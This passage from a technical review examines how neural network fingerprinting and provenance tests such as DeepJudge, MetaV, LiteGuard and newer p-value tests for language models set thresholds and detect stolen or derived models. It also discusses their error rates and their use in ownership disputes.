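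More varied controls would make the test fairer but worse at detecting copies. Suppose the controls had the same average RobD of 0.923 but twice the standard deviation, 0.052. The bound for one new independent model would fall from 0.86 to 0.79, and multiplying by 0.9 would give a threshold of 0.711. The average network extracted with CIFAR-100 photographs, at 0.715, would go undetected. Under the rule that Chen and colleagues seem to have used, the threshold would fall only from about 0.82 to 0.81, because the average of 24 models is fairly stable even if individual models vary a lot. Their rule would still catch the extracted copies, but it would barely adjust for the greater variation among independent models.

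Another problem is that Chen and colleagues set the thresholds with the same control networks they use to show that DeepJudge doesn't make false accusations. The threshold is below the controls' average by design, so the average control would be expected to pass. A better check would set the threshold with one group of controls and test it on another. Even then, 24 models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A test that wrongly flags 12% of independent models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 24.

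### Three policies and whom they favour

The threshold also divides the risk of error between the owner and the accused. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare three ways for a judge to set it. They mainly study deliberate false accusations, but the choice affects honest disputes too. Their similarity score is the percentage of test inputs for which a model gives the label named in the owner's claim. A higher score means the models are more alike, so a suspect counts as a copy if it scores above the threshold.

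The table shows the resulting thresholds for Lukas et al.'s method, which uses adversarial examples designed to fool copies but not independent models.

| Policy | How the judge sets the threshold | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Highest score among several independent models | 28.0% | 14.0% | The owner |
| Mixed | Average of independent and extracted models | 57.5% | 30.0% | Neither side strongly |
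| Extracted | Lowest score among several extracted copies | 87.0% | 46.0% | The accused |

A CIFAR-10 suspect with a score of 50% is a copy under the first policy and independent under the other two. The first policy makes it hard for a thief to escape, but an innocent model will be called a copy if it is even slightly more similar to the original than the judge's own independent examples. Under the third policy, false accusations are much less likely, but a thief can escape by altering the copy until it scores slightly below the judge's copies. Liu and colleagues consider the mixed policy the most sensible for real use.

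The third policy depends heavily on which copies the judge makes. Liu and colleagues query the original model for labels and then fine-tune the original itself on those labels. The resulting "extracted models" start from the original's weights and remain very similar to it, which helps explain thresholds as high as 87%. Networks trained from scratch on the original's answers would probably score lower. If the judge included a few of those, the threshold would fall and the policy would be less favourable to the accused.

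In one case, the order of the policies reverses. When Liu and colleagues tested a watermark called EWE on a collection of face photographs, the highest-scoring independent model had 3.7% and the lowest-scoring copy had 2.0%. No threshold can separate groups that overlap like this. The mixed policy still produces a threshold of 2.9%, and a judge who saw only that number would not know that the test had failed. Any threshold should therefore be reported with the scores of both groups.

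DeepJudge follows the first policy, since it sets its thresholds using independent models alone. It is stricter than the basic version, which, applied to distances, would use the closest control's distance as the threshold. For CIFAR-10 RobD, the closest of 24 controls was probably at around 0.87, while DeepJudge's threshold was 0.816.

Liu and colleagues argue that the judge should set one threshold for all claims before receiving any. To do this, the judge has to train a source model and create test inputs, just as an accuser would. DeepJudge leaves the choice of controls and factor to whoever runs the test, often the owner. An owner who wanted a generous threshold could choose controls unusually far from the reference model.

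However, one number can't serve every kind of model. This table gives the average distances of Chen and colleagues' controls and the resulting thresholds.

| Task | RobD of controls | RobD threshold | JSD of controls | JSD threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.96 | 0.852 | 0.61 | 0.538 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 0.816 | 0.61 | 0.537 |
| Spoken commands | 0.83 | 0.727 | 0.46 | 0.405 |
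| ImageNet | 0.75 | 0.659 | 0.41 | 0.356 |

If a judge applied the CIFAR-10 thresholds to the ImageNet networks, the average independent model would fall below both and count as a copy. Liu and colleagues' own thresholds also differ between datasets. A court could instead fix the procedure for all claims: how many controls to train, how varied they must be, which bound to calculate and what margin to apply. The procedure would then determine the threshold for each kind of model, and neither side could adjust it.

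### The case for a fixed threshold

Despite these problems, a threshold set in advance has advantages in a dispute. The accused developer can check it by training another set of controls, measuring the same distances and repeating a short calculation. A judge who knows nothing about neural networks can see whether 0.715 is less than 0.816. Neither party can change the threshold after learning which side of it the suspect falls on.

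A small change in the threshold can sometimes reverse the verdict. The poorly extracted CIFAR-10 networks were not judged to be copies because their average JSD, 0.541, was just above the threshold. If Chen and colleagues had used a factor of 0.91 instead of 0.90, the threshold would have been 0.543, and a network with the average JSD would have counted as a copy. Neither factor is better justified than the other, so an owner who could choose the factor after seeing the distances could choose the verdict. Park and colleagues set DeepJudge's thresholds after seeing their test results, which is acceptable for comparing methods in a laboratory but would be hard to defend in court.

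The tester can report results for every possible threshold, rather than just a fixed one, with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of known copies that the test catches against the share of independent models that it wrongly flags, with each point showing the result at one threshold. A curve that rises steeply towards the top left corner means that the test can catch most copies with few false alarms, while a diagonal line means that it does no better than guessing. The AUC figures used to compare methods are the areas under these curves.

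The curve lets a reader choose the balance between false alarms and missed copies. An owner screening thousands of apps might accept many false alarms because a closer look follows, but a court would want very few. Even the 5% limit that Godinot and colleagues set on false alarms would be high for accusations, because an owner who tested 1,000 unrelated models could expect up to 50 false alarms.

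A good curve also doesn't guarantee correct verdicts. Chen and colleagues report an AUC of 1 for both RobD and JSD on 54 CIFAR-10 models, 30 of them copies and 24 independent. Some threshold therefore separates the two groups perfectly, but the tester has to find it before knowing which models are copies. The number of independent models also limits how precisely the tester can measure the false-alarm rate. With 24 of them, a single false alarm is a rate of 4.2%, so the tester can't measure a rate of 1%. Yang and colleagues tested LiteGuard on 100 independent models with various architectures, where one false alarm is a rate of 1%, but that is still too few models to show that a test is wrong only once in 1,000 cases.

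Godinot and colleagues point out that fingerprinting methods have no theoretical guarantee about false alarms, so their users have to rely on experiments like these. Some newer tests, including several for language models, are designed to give a p-value, which is the probability of a match at least this close if the models were unrelated.

### Training a network to decide

Another neural network can also make the decision. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2022) designed *MetaV* to work for tasks other than classification, where labels and decision boundaries may not exist. They train a set of test inputs together with a network called a verifier, which learns to distinguish the outputs of known copies from those of known independent models. To test a suspect, the owner runs it on all the inputs, joins its outputs into one list and feeds the list to the verifier, which produces a score for how likely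 the suspect is to be a copy.

This removes some of the arbitrary choices in DeepJudge. Training determines how much weight each output gets, so nobody has to decide that RobD and JSD deserve one vote each. The verifier can also use combinations of answers that no one has defined as a distance. Two pieces of evidence that always agree don't automatically count double, as they would in a vote.

The drawback is that it needs many example models. For a network with 100 classes and 100 test inputs, the list has 10,000 numbers, so a verifier with 100 neurons in its first layer would have a million weights in that layer alone. The pixels of the test inputs add another 307,200 numbers to adjust. With only a few example models, training can easily overfit, finding settings that separate those examples perfectly but fail on new ones. Yang and colleagues therefore give each of LiteGuard's inputs its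 own small scoring rule. For CIFAR-100, each pair of input and rule has 3,172 adjustable numbers, and LiteGuard trains the pairs separately.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that the size of MetaV's verifier is a large part of its difficulty. When they replaced it with LiteGuard's small rules, MetaV's AUC on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.676 to 0.793. Giving LiteGuard the large verifier lowered its AUC from 0.936 to 0.809. Adding test inputs improved MetaV up to a point and then made it worse, while LiteGuard kept improving. However, Yang and colleagues developed LiteGuard as a rival to MetaV, and they ran these tests with very few example models. MetaV improved when it had more of them. On the task of predicting molecular properties, its AUC rose from 0.598 with one model on each side to 0.849 with ten.

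A learned verifier also needs a threshold. LiteGuard classifies the suspect as a copy if its average score is above a cut-off between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% probability of copying, because the score depends on which example models the training program used and how many of each kind. Godinot and colleagues observe that an owner needs a pool of unrelated models to set the cut-off, whether the method uses a distance or a trained classifier. The questions about which controls to choose therefore apply to both.

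A court would also find the verifier harder to examine. If DeepJudge flags a model, the accused developer can see that the model got only 40% of the altered photographs right and argue that this is due to poor training. It is much harder to dispute a score from a network with a million weights. The developer could ask to run the verifier on their own models that are provably independent and see how many it flags. But the owner would have to hand over the verifier and the test inputs, and a copier who got them could train a stolen model to get a low score.

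## Which copies the test caught and which it missed

In 2021 Chen and colleagues tested DeepJudge on more than 300 networks in four families. Three classify images, and the fourth recognises ten spoken words. All the networks are small by today's standards. The digit classifier has about 108,000 weights. The largest network, a standard design called VGG-16 trained on 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, has about 34 million.

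Each family has one reference model, trained on half of the available data. Chen and colleagues made six copies of it for each type of fine-tuning or pruning, and trained 24 independent models for comparison. Since every copy in a family comes from the same reference model, the results show how much copies vary, but not whether a different reference model would have been as easy to protect.

### Fine-tuned and pruned copies

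The table gives the average RobD, the gap in accuracy on adversarial examples, for each kind of copy.

| How the copy was made | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Spoken words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer fine-tuned | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Every layer fine-tuned | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Last layer reset, every layer retrained | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 20% of weights pruned | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
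| 60% of weights pruned | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Threshold | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Every kind of copy averaged below the threshold on all six distances. On CIFAR-10, independent models averaged about 0.92, and their separation from the copies was perfect. Even the most distant copies in the table, spoken-word networks with a reset last layer, were at about 60% of their threshold.

Resetting the last layer and heavy pruning changed the networks most, but in different places. For the ImageNet network, the reset produced the highest RobD, 0.19, but a NOD (the average gap between matching neurons) of only 0.03. Heavy pruning produced a slightly lower RobD, 0.16, and a much higher NOD, 0.77. This is probably because a new last layer changes how the network turns features into labels but leaves the early layers much as they were, whereas pruning deletes small weights throughout the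 network. Both NOD values were far below the threshold of 3.48.

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with more data or a higher learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights larger, clearly raised the black-box distances but had little effect on the white-box ones. Pruning more weights raised both.

Heavily modifying a copy to escape detection makes it much less accurate. Quadrupling the learning rate reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 copies by about 20%. The ImageNet copies with a reset last layer were 53% accurate, compared with 74% for the original, and were still far from the threshold.

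These results are good, but detecting fine-tuned copies later turned out to be the easiest part of the problem. In tests by Godinot and colleagues, even random photographs were enough to detect every one.

### Extracted copies

Chen and colleagues extracted three of the four reference models, all except the ImageNet one, and gave each copy the same architecture as its original. The next table shows the averages, with the thresholds in brackets.

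| Original and source of the queries | Copy's accuracy | RobD | JSD | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (98.5% accurate): altered test images | 83.6% | 0.866 (0.852) | 0.596 (0.538) | Not a copy |
| Digits: pictures of clothing | 94.8% | 0.491 (0.852) | 0.273 (0.538) | Copy |
| Digits: images built from noise | 88.7% | 0.175 (0.852) | 0.141 (0.538) | Copy |
| CIFAR-10 (84.8% accurate): altered test images | 40.3% | 0.497 (0.816) | 0.541 (0.537) | Not a copy |
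| CIFAR-10: photographs from CIFAR-100 | 74.4% | 0.715 (0.816) | 0.436 (0.537) | Copy |
| CIFAR-10: images built from noise | 67.1% | 0.144 (0.816) | 0.249 (0.537) | Copy |
| Spoken words (94.9% accurate): altered test recordings | 40.1% | 0.381 (0.727) | 0.470 (0.405) | Not a copy |
| Spoken words: other speech recordings | 86.6% | 0.618 (0.727) | 0.303 (0.405) | Copy |

A ninth attempt, to extract the spoken-word network with inputs built from noise, never reached 20% accuracy, so there was nothing to test.

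All three missed copies came from the method based on altered test examples. Chen and colleagues argue that such poor copies are not successful extractions, which is convincing for the two with about 40% accuracy.

It is less convincing for the digit classifier, because that copy kept 85% of the original's accuracy. The CIFAR-10 copy built from noise kept only 79%, yet it counts among the successful extractions that DeepJudge caught. Chen and colleagues define a theft as successful if the copy matches the original's performance, and none of the CIFAR-10 extractions did. They seem to have decided which thefts counted as successful after seeing the results.

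Both distances missed a digit reader that counts as a copy under the rule of descent. It gets one digit in six wrong, while the original gets about one in 67 wrong, so it would be hard to sell.

### Does better copying make detection easier?

Chen and colleagues argued that better copies are easier to catch. To check this, they measured both black-box distances repeatedly during an extraction. The distances fell as the copy improved when the extraction used queries from a related collection or from noise, but not when it used altered test examples.

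For both digits and CIFAR-10, the extracted copy built from noise was less accurate than the one made with related pictures, but much closer to the original model. On CIFAR-10 it was seven percentage points less accurate, and its RobD was 0.144, compared with 0.715. Poor accuracy can lower RobD by itself, but JSD was also lower, at 0.249 compared with 0.436. By RobD, the copy built from noise was even closer to the original than the copies with every layer fine-tuned, although those had started from the original's weights.

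The source of the queries may explain this. Someone who sends photographs from CIFAR-100 learns how the reference model treats natural pictures. The noise-based method keeps adjusting its many images using the results of earlier queries, so it probably explores parts of the decision boundary that natural pictures seldom reach. DeepJudge's adversarial examples may lie in those same parts. Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation.

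The argument therefore holds for more faithful copies, but not always for more accurate ones. The most accurate CIFAR-10 extraction also had the highest RobD, at 88% of the threshold. DeepJudge still caught it, but only by a small margin, even though the thief had made no effort to hide.

### Copiers who know the test

DeepJudge caught three kinds of CIFAR-10 copy with only four of six votes. All three simulate theft by someone who knew about the test. In one, the thief knew only which distances the test measures, and in the other two, the thief also had the test inputs. For two of the three kinds, all four votes came from the white-box distances.

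| Altered copy | Accuracy | RobD (threshold 0.816) | JSD (threshold 0.537) | Black-box votes | White-box votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against the black-box inputs | 81.4% | 0.985 | 0.665 | 0 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Trained to resist adversarial examples in general | 74.5% | 0.939 | 0.637 | 0 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Trained against the white-box inputs | 71.9% | 0.519 | 0.372 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |

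A black-box test would have cleared the first two with no votes against them. On both distances, they were even farther from the reference model than the average independent network was. This is a serious gap for an owner limited to black-box access, at least until a court orders fuller access.

A thief who had the black-box inputs could make a copy that escaped the test while losing only about three percentage points of accuracy, roughly as much as ordinary fine-tuning loses on this network. Making a copy resistant to adversarial examples in general lowered its accuracy by about ten points.

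The white-box distances worked well in the first two cases, where NOD was 0.38 and 0.68 against a threshold of 1.79. Chen and colleagues argue that a thief can easily retrain a network to give different answers on a fixed set of inputs, but they go too far in claiming that the thief could hardly change the activation of every hidden neuron without training the whole network again. Reordering the neurons in a layer, as described earlier, would upset all the white-box comparisons without any retraining, unless the tester first worked out which neurons correspond. None of the altered copies combined changes aimed at both kinds of distance.

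Chen and colleagues argue that the owner can address the two black-box failures by making new inputs. When the thief had trained against a known set, adversarial examples built from different seeds separated the copies from independent models again. This is a good answer because the copies had learned to handle particular pictures, and the owner can make more in seconds, while the thief has to retrain.

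Once the other side has seen a set of inputs, the owner can't rely on them for another test, because the other side could train its model against them. In a lawsuit, the accused developer would reasonably want to examine the inputs, which conflicts with keeping them secret. To resolve this, the developer could first deposit a fixed version of its model with the court. The owner could then generate new inputs and disclose them, since the deposited model could no longer be trained against them.

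The answer to general resistance is weaker. Chen and colleagues replaced the easy seeds with photographs that the reference model classified with low confidence, and RobD again distinguished copies from independent models. They suggest that these photographs start close to the decision boundary, so a small permitted change can still push them across it, even after the thief's training has smoothed it.

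But the owner has to know that a change of seeds is needed. The only evidence is a ROC curve, which doesn't show that a threshold chosen beforehand would work with the new seeds. Independent models would also respond differently to harder pictures, so the tester would have to measure the controls again. An owner who tries hard seeds only after the suspect has been cleared on easy ones gets a second chance to accuse, which makes a false alarm more likely.

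Using hard seeds from the start might not solve the problem either, since such photographs yielded no usable inputs for AnaFP, Yang and colleagues' method. Running both sets on every suspect would be safer, with thresholds fixed in advance that allow for the extra test.

Godinot and colleagues point out that a thief who controls a service can also leave the network unchanged and instead process the images before the network receives them, or blur the answers before returning them. DeepJudge's black-box inputs depend on faint changes to pixels, so processing the images could plausibly weaken the test. Chen and colleagues altered only the networks in their experiments, so they did not test this.

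### Later tests by other researchers

The fullest later evaluation is a 2024 comparison by Luan and colleagues, though it is not entirely independent because Jingyi Wang co-wrote both it and the original paper. Their collection covers four architectures and includes 120 independent models. They used half of these models to set thresholds and the other half to check for false alarms, which avoids a weakness in the original experiments.

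| How the suspect was made | Black-box DeepJudge | White-box DeepJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, retrained, pruned or stored at lower precision | 96 of 96 caught | 96 of 96 caught |
| Retrained for a new task | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Distilled into another architecture | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Extracted into another architecture | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Independent | 1 of 60 wrongly flagged | 0 of 60 wrongly flagged |

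The top row confirms Chen and colleagues' results for copies that keep the original's design and task. The black-box and white-box versions of the test each caught 108 of the 126 derived models but missed different ones, usually because the distances couldn't be computed. A tester with full access who used whatever distances were available would have caught 120. The other six were all networks trained on the original's outputs.

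The perfect white-box score on new tasks agrees with Chen and colleagues' experiment on house numbers. The complete failure that Park and colleagues reported is the exception. The extraction results also cover copies with a different architecture, which Chen and colleagues never tested. The black-box test caught most of these copies but missed a third.

One false alarm among 60 is encouraging, but Luan and colleagues' collection leaves out the hard case of two developers who separately fine-tune the same public network. The originals that they fine-tuned, pruned and extracted all began as public networks trained on ImageNet, while the independent models began from random weights.

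Luan and colleagues also ran black-box DeepJudge on the older collection that came with ModelDiff. DeepJudge caught all 36 pruned copies, including 12 that had lost 80% of their weights. IPGuard caught two of those 12, and ModelDiff caught nine. DeepJudge also caught all 12 distilled copies but missed all 12 extracted ones. It raised no false alarms on 28 independent models.

The contrast between distilled and extracted copies probably reflects what each learned from. Godinot and colleagues report that some copies in that collection were trained on the original's probabilities and others only on its labels, which give much less information about where the decision boundary lies. Weak controls may also have let more copies through by lowering the RobD threshold. Luan and colleagues warn that the independent models used as controls there were far less accurate than the originals, in one example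 55% against 80%.

Researchers have mostly stopped testing DeepJudge. Godinot and colleagues did not run it. In 2026, Geng and colleagues cited it but compared their method with IPGuard and newer alternatives instead, and Yang and colleagues also left it out of their comparisons. So there is no direct evidence of how it would rank against the methods of 2026, or how well it would do on the copies that are hard for those methods to detect.

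Luan and colleagues' later tests of DeepJudge didn't extend it to larger networks. Their largest, ResNet-50, has about 25 million weights, fewer than the VGG-16 that Chen and colleagues had already used. Luan and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not carry over to text or to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Outside image classification, the two teams ran DeepJudge on only one network, which recognises ten spoken words.

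## Tests that state their probability of error, and their use on language models

DeepJudge's thresholds have no known false-alarm rate. In 2025, researchers published three tests for language models. Each calculates the probability that a match as close as the observed one would occur by chance if the suspect model were unrelated to the reference model.

That assumption is the null hypothesis, and the calculated probability is the p-value. Suppose each model has a layer of five neurons, and the owner pairs each neuron in the reference model with a similar one in the suspect, using each neuron once. Every neuron pairs with the one in the same position in the other model. If the suspect is independent, its neurons are in no particular order, so all 120 possible pairings (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) are equally likely. The p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008.

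The tester rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below a significance level, often 0.05. Someone still has to choose this level, but it limits the probability of error. If the null hypothesis is true, a tester who uses 0.05 will wrongly reject it at most 5% of the time. Unlike a RobD threshold, a significance level can be the same for every network, so a court could choose a strict one, such as 0.001, before anyone takes measurements.

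The chance that a suspect model is independent depends on how common copies are as well as on the p-value, so a p-value of 0.008 does not mean that chance is 0.8%. Suppose an owner screens 1,000 models, 10 of which are copies, at a significance level of 0.01. The test will wrongly flag about 10 of the 990 independent models, so even if it flags every copy, about half of the flagged models will be independent.

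The guarantee also applies only to the null hypothesis tested. Two models can be statistically dependent even though neither is a copy of the other, and the three tests define independence differently.

### Shuffled copies of the reference model

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models started from separate random weights. The test requires both models' weights but not their training data.

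The method uses the fact that shuffling a layer's neurons need not change a network's answers. Random starting weights favour no particular order, and ordinary training treats all the neurons alike. Each shuffled version of the reference model is therefore one that the same training could just as easily have produced. The tester makes, say, 99 shuffled versions, measures how close each is to the suspect, and does the same for the original:

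p = (1 + number of shuffled versions at least as close as the original) / (1 + number of shuffled versions)

An independent suspect is no more likely to be close to the original than to a version with its neurons shuffled, so the original is equally likely to take any rank from first to hundredth. A fine-tuned copy keeps the original's order of neurons, so it is closer to the original than to any of the 99 shuffled versions, and p is 0.01. The p-value is exact, meaning it doesn't rely on a bell curve or a large sample.

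Earlier researchers had found that the distance between two models' weights is sometimes larger for related models than for unrelated ones, so no cut-off on that distance can separate the two groups. Zhu and colleagues separated them by using this procedure to convert the same distance into a p-value. They suggest that comparing each distance with those of shuffled versions puts all the distances on a common scale.

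With 99 shuffled versions, p can't go below 0.01. To get smaller values without making more versions, Zhu and colleagues pair the neurons, as in the five-neuron example, and calculate how closely the pairing follows the original order. The measure's distribution for random orders is known, so it converts directly into a p-value. The tester then combines the p-values from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the architecture of Llama-7B, a language model from Meta with about seven billion weights. Six of the models were trained separately, and the rest are fine-tuned versions of those six. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and all of these had extremely small p-values, several below 10⁻³⁰⁷. One related model, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third as many as were used to train Llama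 2 itself. Four independent models had p-values between 0.16 and 0.88 when compared with Llama 2. At a significance level of 0.05, the test should falsely flag about seven of the 141 independent pairs, but a much stricter level would remove nearly all of these false alarms and still detect the copies.

Comparing outputs worked less well. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so Zhu and colleagues could calculate JSD much as DeepJudge does for image classes. But CodeLlama, which is derived from Llama 2, had a higher JSD from Llama 2 than two independent models did.

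Zhu and colleagues also applied the weight test to a leaked model, Miqu. According to Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, an anonymous user uploaded Miqu to the model-sharing site Hugging Face in January 2024. The head of the French company Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a business partner. Zhu and colleagues found that Miqu was not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B, again with a p-value too small for the computer to store. Two other models with the same architecture had p-values of 0.54 and 0.57. The result is strong evidence of shared weights, but it does not show whether Mistral had permission to use them.

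The p-value is exact as long as the reference model's training treated its neurons alike. The test assumes nothing about the suspect model, so the owner doesn't have to trust its developer. However, the guarantee limits false alarms, not missed copies. If someone fine-tuned a copy of the model and then shuffled its neurons, the copy would probably get a high p-value and pass as independent.

### A version that withstands shuffling

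Zhu and colleagues' second test deals with this evasion. In certain layers of Llama's design, each neuron computes two numbers, the gate and the up-projection. The network passes the gate through a non-linear function, then multiplies the result by the up-projection. A copier who moves a neuron's gate has to move its up-projection to the same place, or the network will produce different outputs. The tester pairs the two models' neurons once by their gates and once by their up-projections, then checks whether the two pairings agree. They agree in a shuffled copy, whatever the new order.

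Zhu and colleagues have no proof of how often the two pairings would agree in independent models, so the result is no longer an exact p-value. In practice it behaved like one, because the results for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. Every related pair gave a result at or below the smallest number the computer could store.

The second test also works if the two models have different architectures. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which layers of the larger model the smaller model's layers came from. For networks without gates, such as GPT-2, the tester trains a gated layer to imitate the original layer and tests that instead. A fine-tuned version of GPT-2 scored about 10⁻⁶¹, while independent models scored between 0.36 and 0.77. To simulate a determined copier, Zhu and colleagues replaced the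 relevant layers of a fine-tuned Llama 2, one at a time, with wider layers trained from scratch. The test still detected the relationship in all 32 cases.

They also trained two models with the same architecture and data but different starting weights and data order. The second test gave p-values of 0.81 after 100 million tokens, 0.44 after 1 billion, 0.34 after 10 billion and 0.03 after 18 billion. Zhu and colleagues count this as a success with no false alarms, but 0.03 is below the usual 0.05 threshold. That result may well be chance, since it is far above the values for real copies. However, the p-value fell at every step, and language models usually train on hundreds of billions of tokens or more. A longer run would show whether the decline continues.

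### Agreement with the parent and with control models

A tester who can't see a suspect model's weights has to rely on its outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same short prompts to the suspect, a candidate parent and several control models. They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", because almost any model would complete them the same way. For each prompt, they record only each model's most likely next token, then count how often the suspect's token matches that of each other model.

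There is one null hypothesis for each control: that the suspect agrees with the candidate parent no more often than with that control. The tester calls the suspect derived only after rejecting all of them. Each comparison uses a z-test, which measures the gap between two shares in units of the variation expected by chance. In its standard form,

z = (a − c) / √[2m(1 − m) / n]

where a is the suspect's rate of agreement with the parent, c is its rate of agreement with the control, m is the average of the two and n is the number of prompts.

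In this invented example, the suspect gives the same next token as the candidate parent on 400 of 1,000 prompts.

| Control | Prompts on which the suspect agrees with it | z | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 4.69 | 0.0000014 | 0.0167 |
| B | 330 | 3.25 | 0.0006 | 0.025 |
| C | 355 | 2.08 | 0.019 | 0.05 |

The limits come from the Holm-Bonferroni method, which corrects for the greater chance of getting a low p-value by chance when making several comparisons. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05. All three are below their limits, so the verdict is that the suspect derives from the parent. If control C had agreed with the suspect on 365 prompts instead of 355, its p-value would have been 0.054 and the verdict would have been the opposite.

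The correction is stricter than necessary for this verdict. The parent has to measure closer to the suspect than every control does, so a single control that is truly as close as the parent will usually prevent a false verdict. Adding controls therefore makes false alarms less likely.

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on over 600 models in two collections from Hugging Face. In the main experiments, the tester searched for a model's parent among all the pretrained models in the collection. With 3,000 prompts per model, precision was 90–95%, meaning that 5–10% of the parents the method named were wrong. Recall, the share of derived models for which it found the parent, was 80–90%. When the tester named one candidate in advance, precision was close to 100%.

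More prompts did not make positive verdicts more reliable. In the collection of smaller models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. Precision can fall because the null hypothesis is about similarity rather than descent. Even if a suspect has no parent in the collection, one model will be closest to it, and with enough prompts any real difference becomes statistically significant. The 5% significance level therefore limits errors in measuring agreement, but not how often the test assigns a parent to a model that has none in the collection.

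Two medical models could agree unusually often because they were trained on similar texts. Good controls would include other medical models, since using only general-purpose ones would make this ordinary agreement look suspicious. When Nikolić and colleagues picked only four controls at random, precision fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the more varied one.

A control can also be too closely related to the parent. Nikolić and colleagues suggest Llama 3.2-3B as a control for Llama 3.2-1B, but Meta pruned both from Llama 3.1-8B. A copy of the smaller model might agree with the larger one nearly as often as with its real parent, so the test could miss it. But if the suspect agrees significantly more with the smaller model, that is better evidence of a specific parent than the same result with an unrelated control.

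The test costs little to run if each query costs little. Choosing prompts on which the parent and control models tend to disagree cut the number of prompts from 3,000 to 500 with similar accuracy, but the formal guarantee does not hold for prompts chosen this way. Nikolić and colleagues did not test the method against copiers who deliberately alter a model's answers to avoid detection.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to suspects with several ancestors. Its null hypothesis is that all the candidates are equally close to the suspect. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the method moves the closest candidate to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the rest, stopping when the test no longer rejects it. In trials with 50 candidates, two of them real ancestors, the list included both in 96% of cases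 and had 2.1 candidates on average.

Qiu and colleagues criticise threshold rules for having no provable control over errors. Their own method guarantees that, with enough prompts, the list will rarely omit a true ancestor, but an accused developer would care more about the opposite error, listing a model that isn't an ancestor. Unrelated models are also seldom equally close to a suspect, so rejecting the null hypothesis that they are doesn't prove descent. The list is better suited to screening candidates for experts to examine, which Qiu and colleagues mention as a typical use.

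### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the order of a reference model's training data to test whether a suspect model descends from it. Language models tend to give slightly higher probabilities to texts from late in their training than to texts from early on. Developers normally shuffle the training data, so the order of the texts is random and specific to one training run. If the suspect's probabilities rise with a text's position in the reference model's training, the suspect probably descends from that run.

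The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the owner's training run. The owner randomly samples the training texts, gets the probability that the suspect assigns to each one, and correlates these probabilities with the order of the texts in training. Under the null hypothesis, every order was equally likely, so the p-value is exact whatever the texts are about.

The correlation is usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. A correlation of r measured on n texts is roughly r√n standard deviations above zero. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 texts give one standard deviation and a p-value of about 0.16, which is too weak to support a conclusion. A million texts give ten standard deviations and a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

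Some texts are easier to predict than others, whatever their position. To reduce this noise, Kuditipudi and colleagues measure how much more probable each text is under the suspect model than under a known independent model. This cut the amount of text needed about tenfold.

They tested 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of language models with public training data. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from small Pythia models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text, so these models were harder to detect but also much less useful. The method also revealed an apparent error in Pythia's documentation. One model that researchers often use appears to have been trained on a different version of the data from the one its makers list, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

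These tests used 100,000 tokens of text for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model. Heavier retraining requires more text. After an OLMo model had trained on a further 2.3 trillion tokens, Kuditipudi and colleagues needed 256 million tokens to get a p-value below 10⁻⁴. The test can also work if a service returns only text, because the owner can estimate the probabilities from the answers.

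Some tests need only text, such as posts from a social media account, and no access to the model that wrote it. One method counts phrases that overlap with different parts of the training data, and it needed several hundred thousand tokens to give a clear result. Another retrains the last part of the reference model on reshuffled data. It needed only a few hundred tokens, but most of the experiments used very small models, and the p-values are approximate.

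The owner has to keep a record of the training order and show at least part of it to anyone who wants to check the result. This is the main practical obstacle, because many companies don't want to reveal their training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only some texts, such as Wikipedia articles. The record would also have to predate the dispute, because an owner who already knew the suspect model's probabilities could invent an order to fit them.

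### What each test means by "independent"

The table compares how the three tests treat cases that matter in a dispute.

| | Shuffled neurons | Agreement with controls | Training order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights of both models | Next tokens from the suspect, the parent and the controls | Owner's training order; suspect's token probabilities |
| Main cost | Comparing weights or activations | 500 to 3,000 prompts per model | 100,000 to 256 million tokens |
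| Suspect trained separately on the same data | Independent | Possible false alarm | Independent, unless it used the same order |
| Suspect trained from scratch on the reference model's answers | Independent | Derived, if its answers are close enough | Not independent in principle |
| Suspect and reference model fine-tuned from the same public model | Not independent | Possible false alarm | Depends on which stage of training the owner uses |

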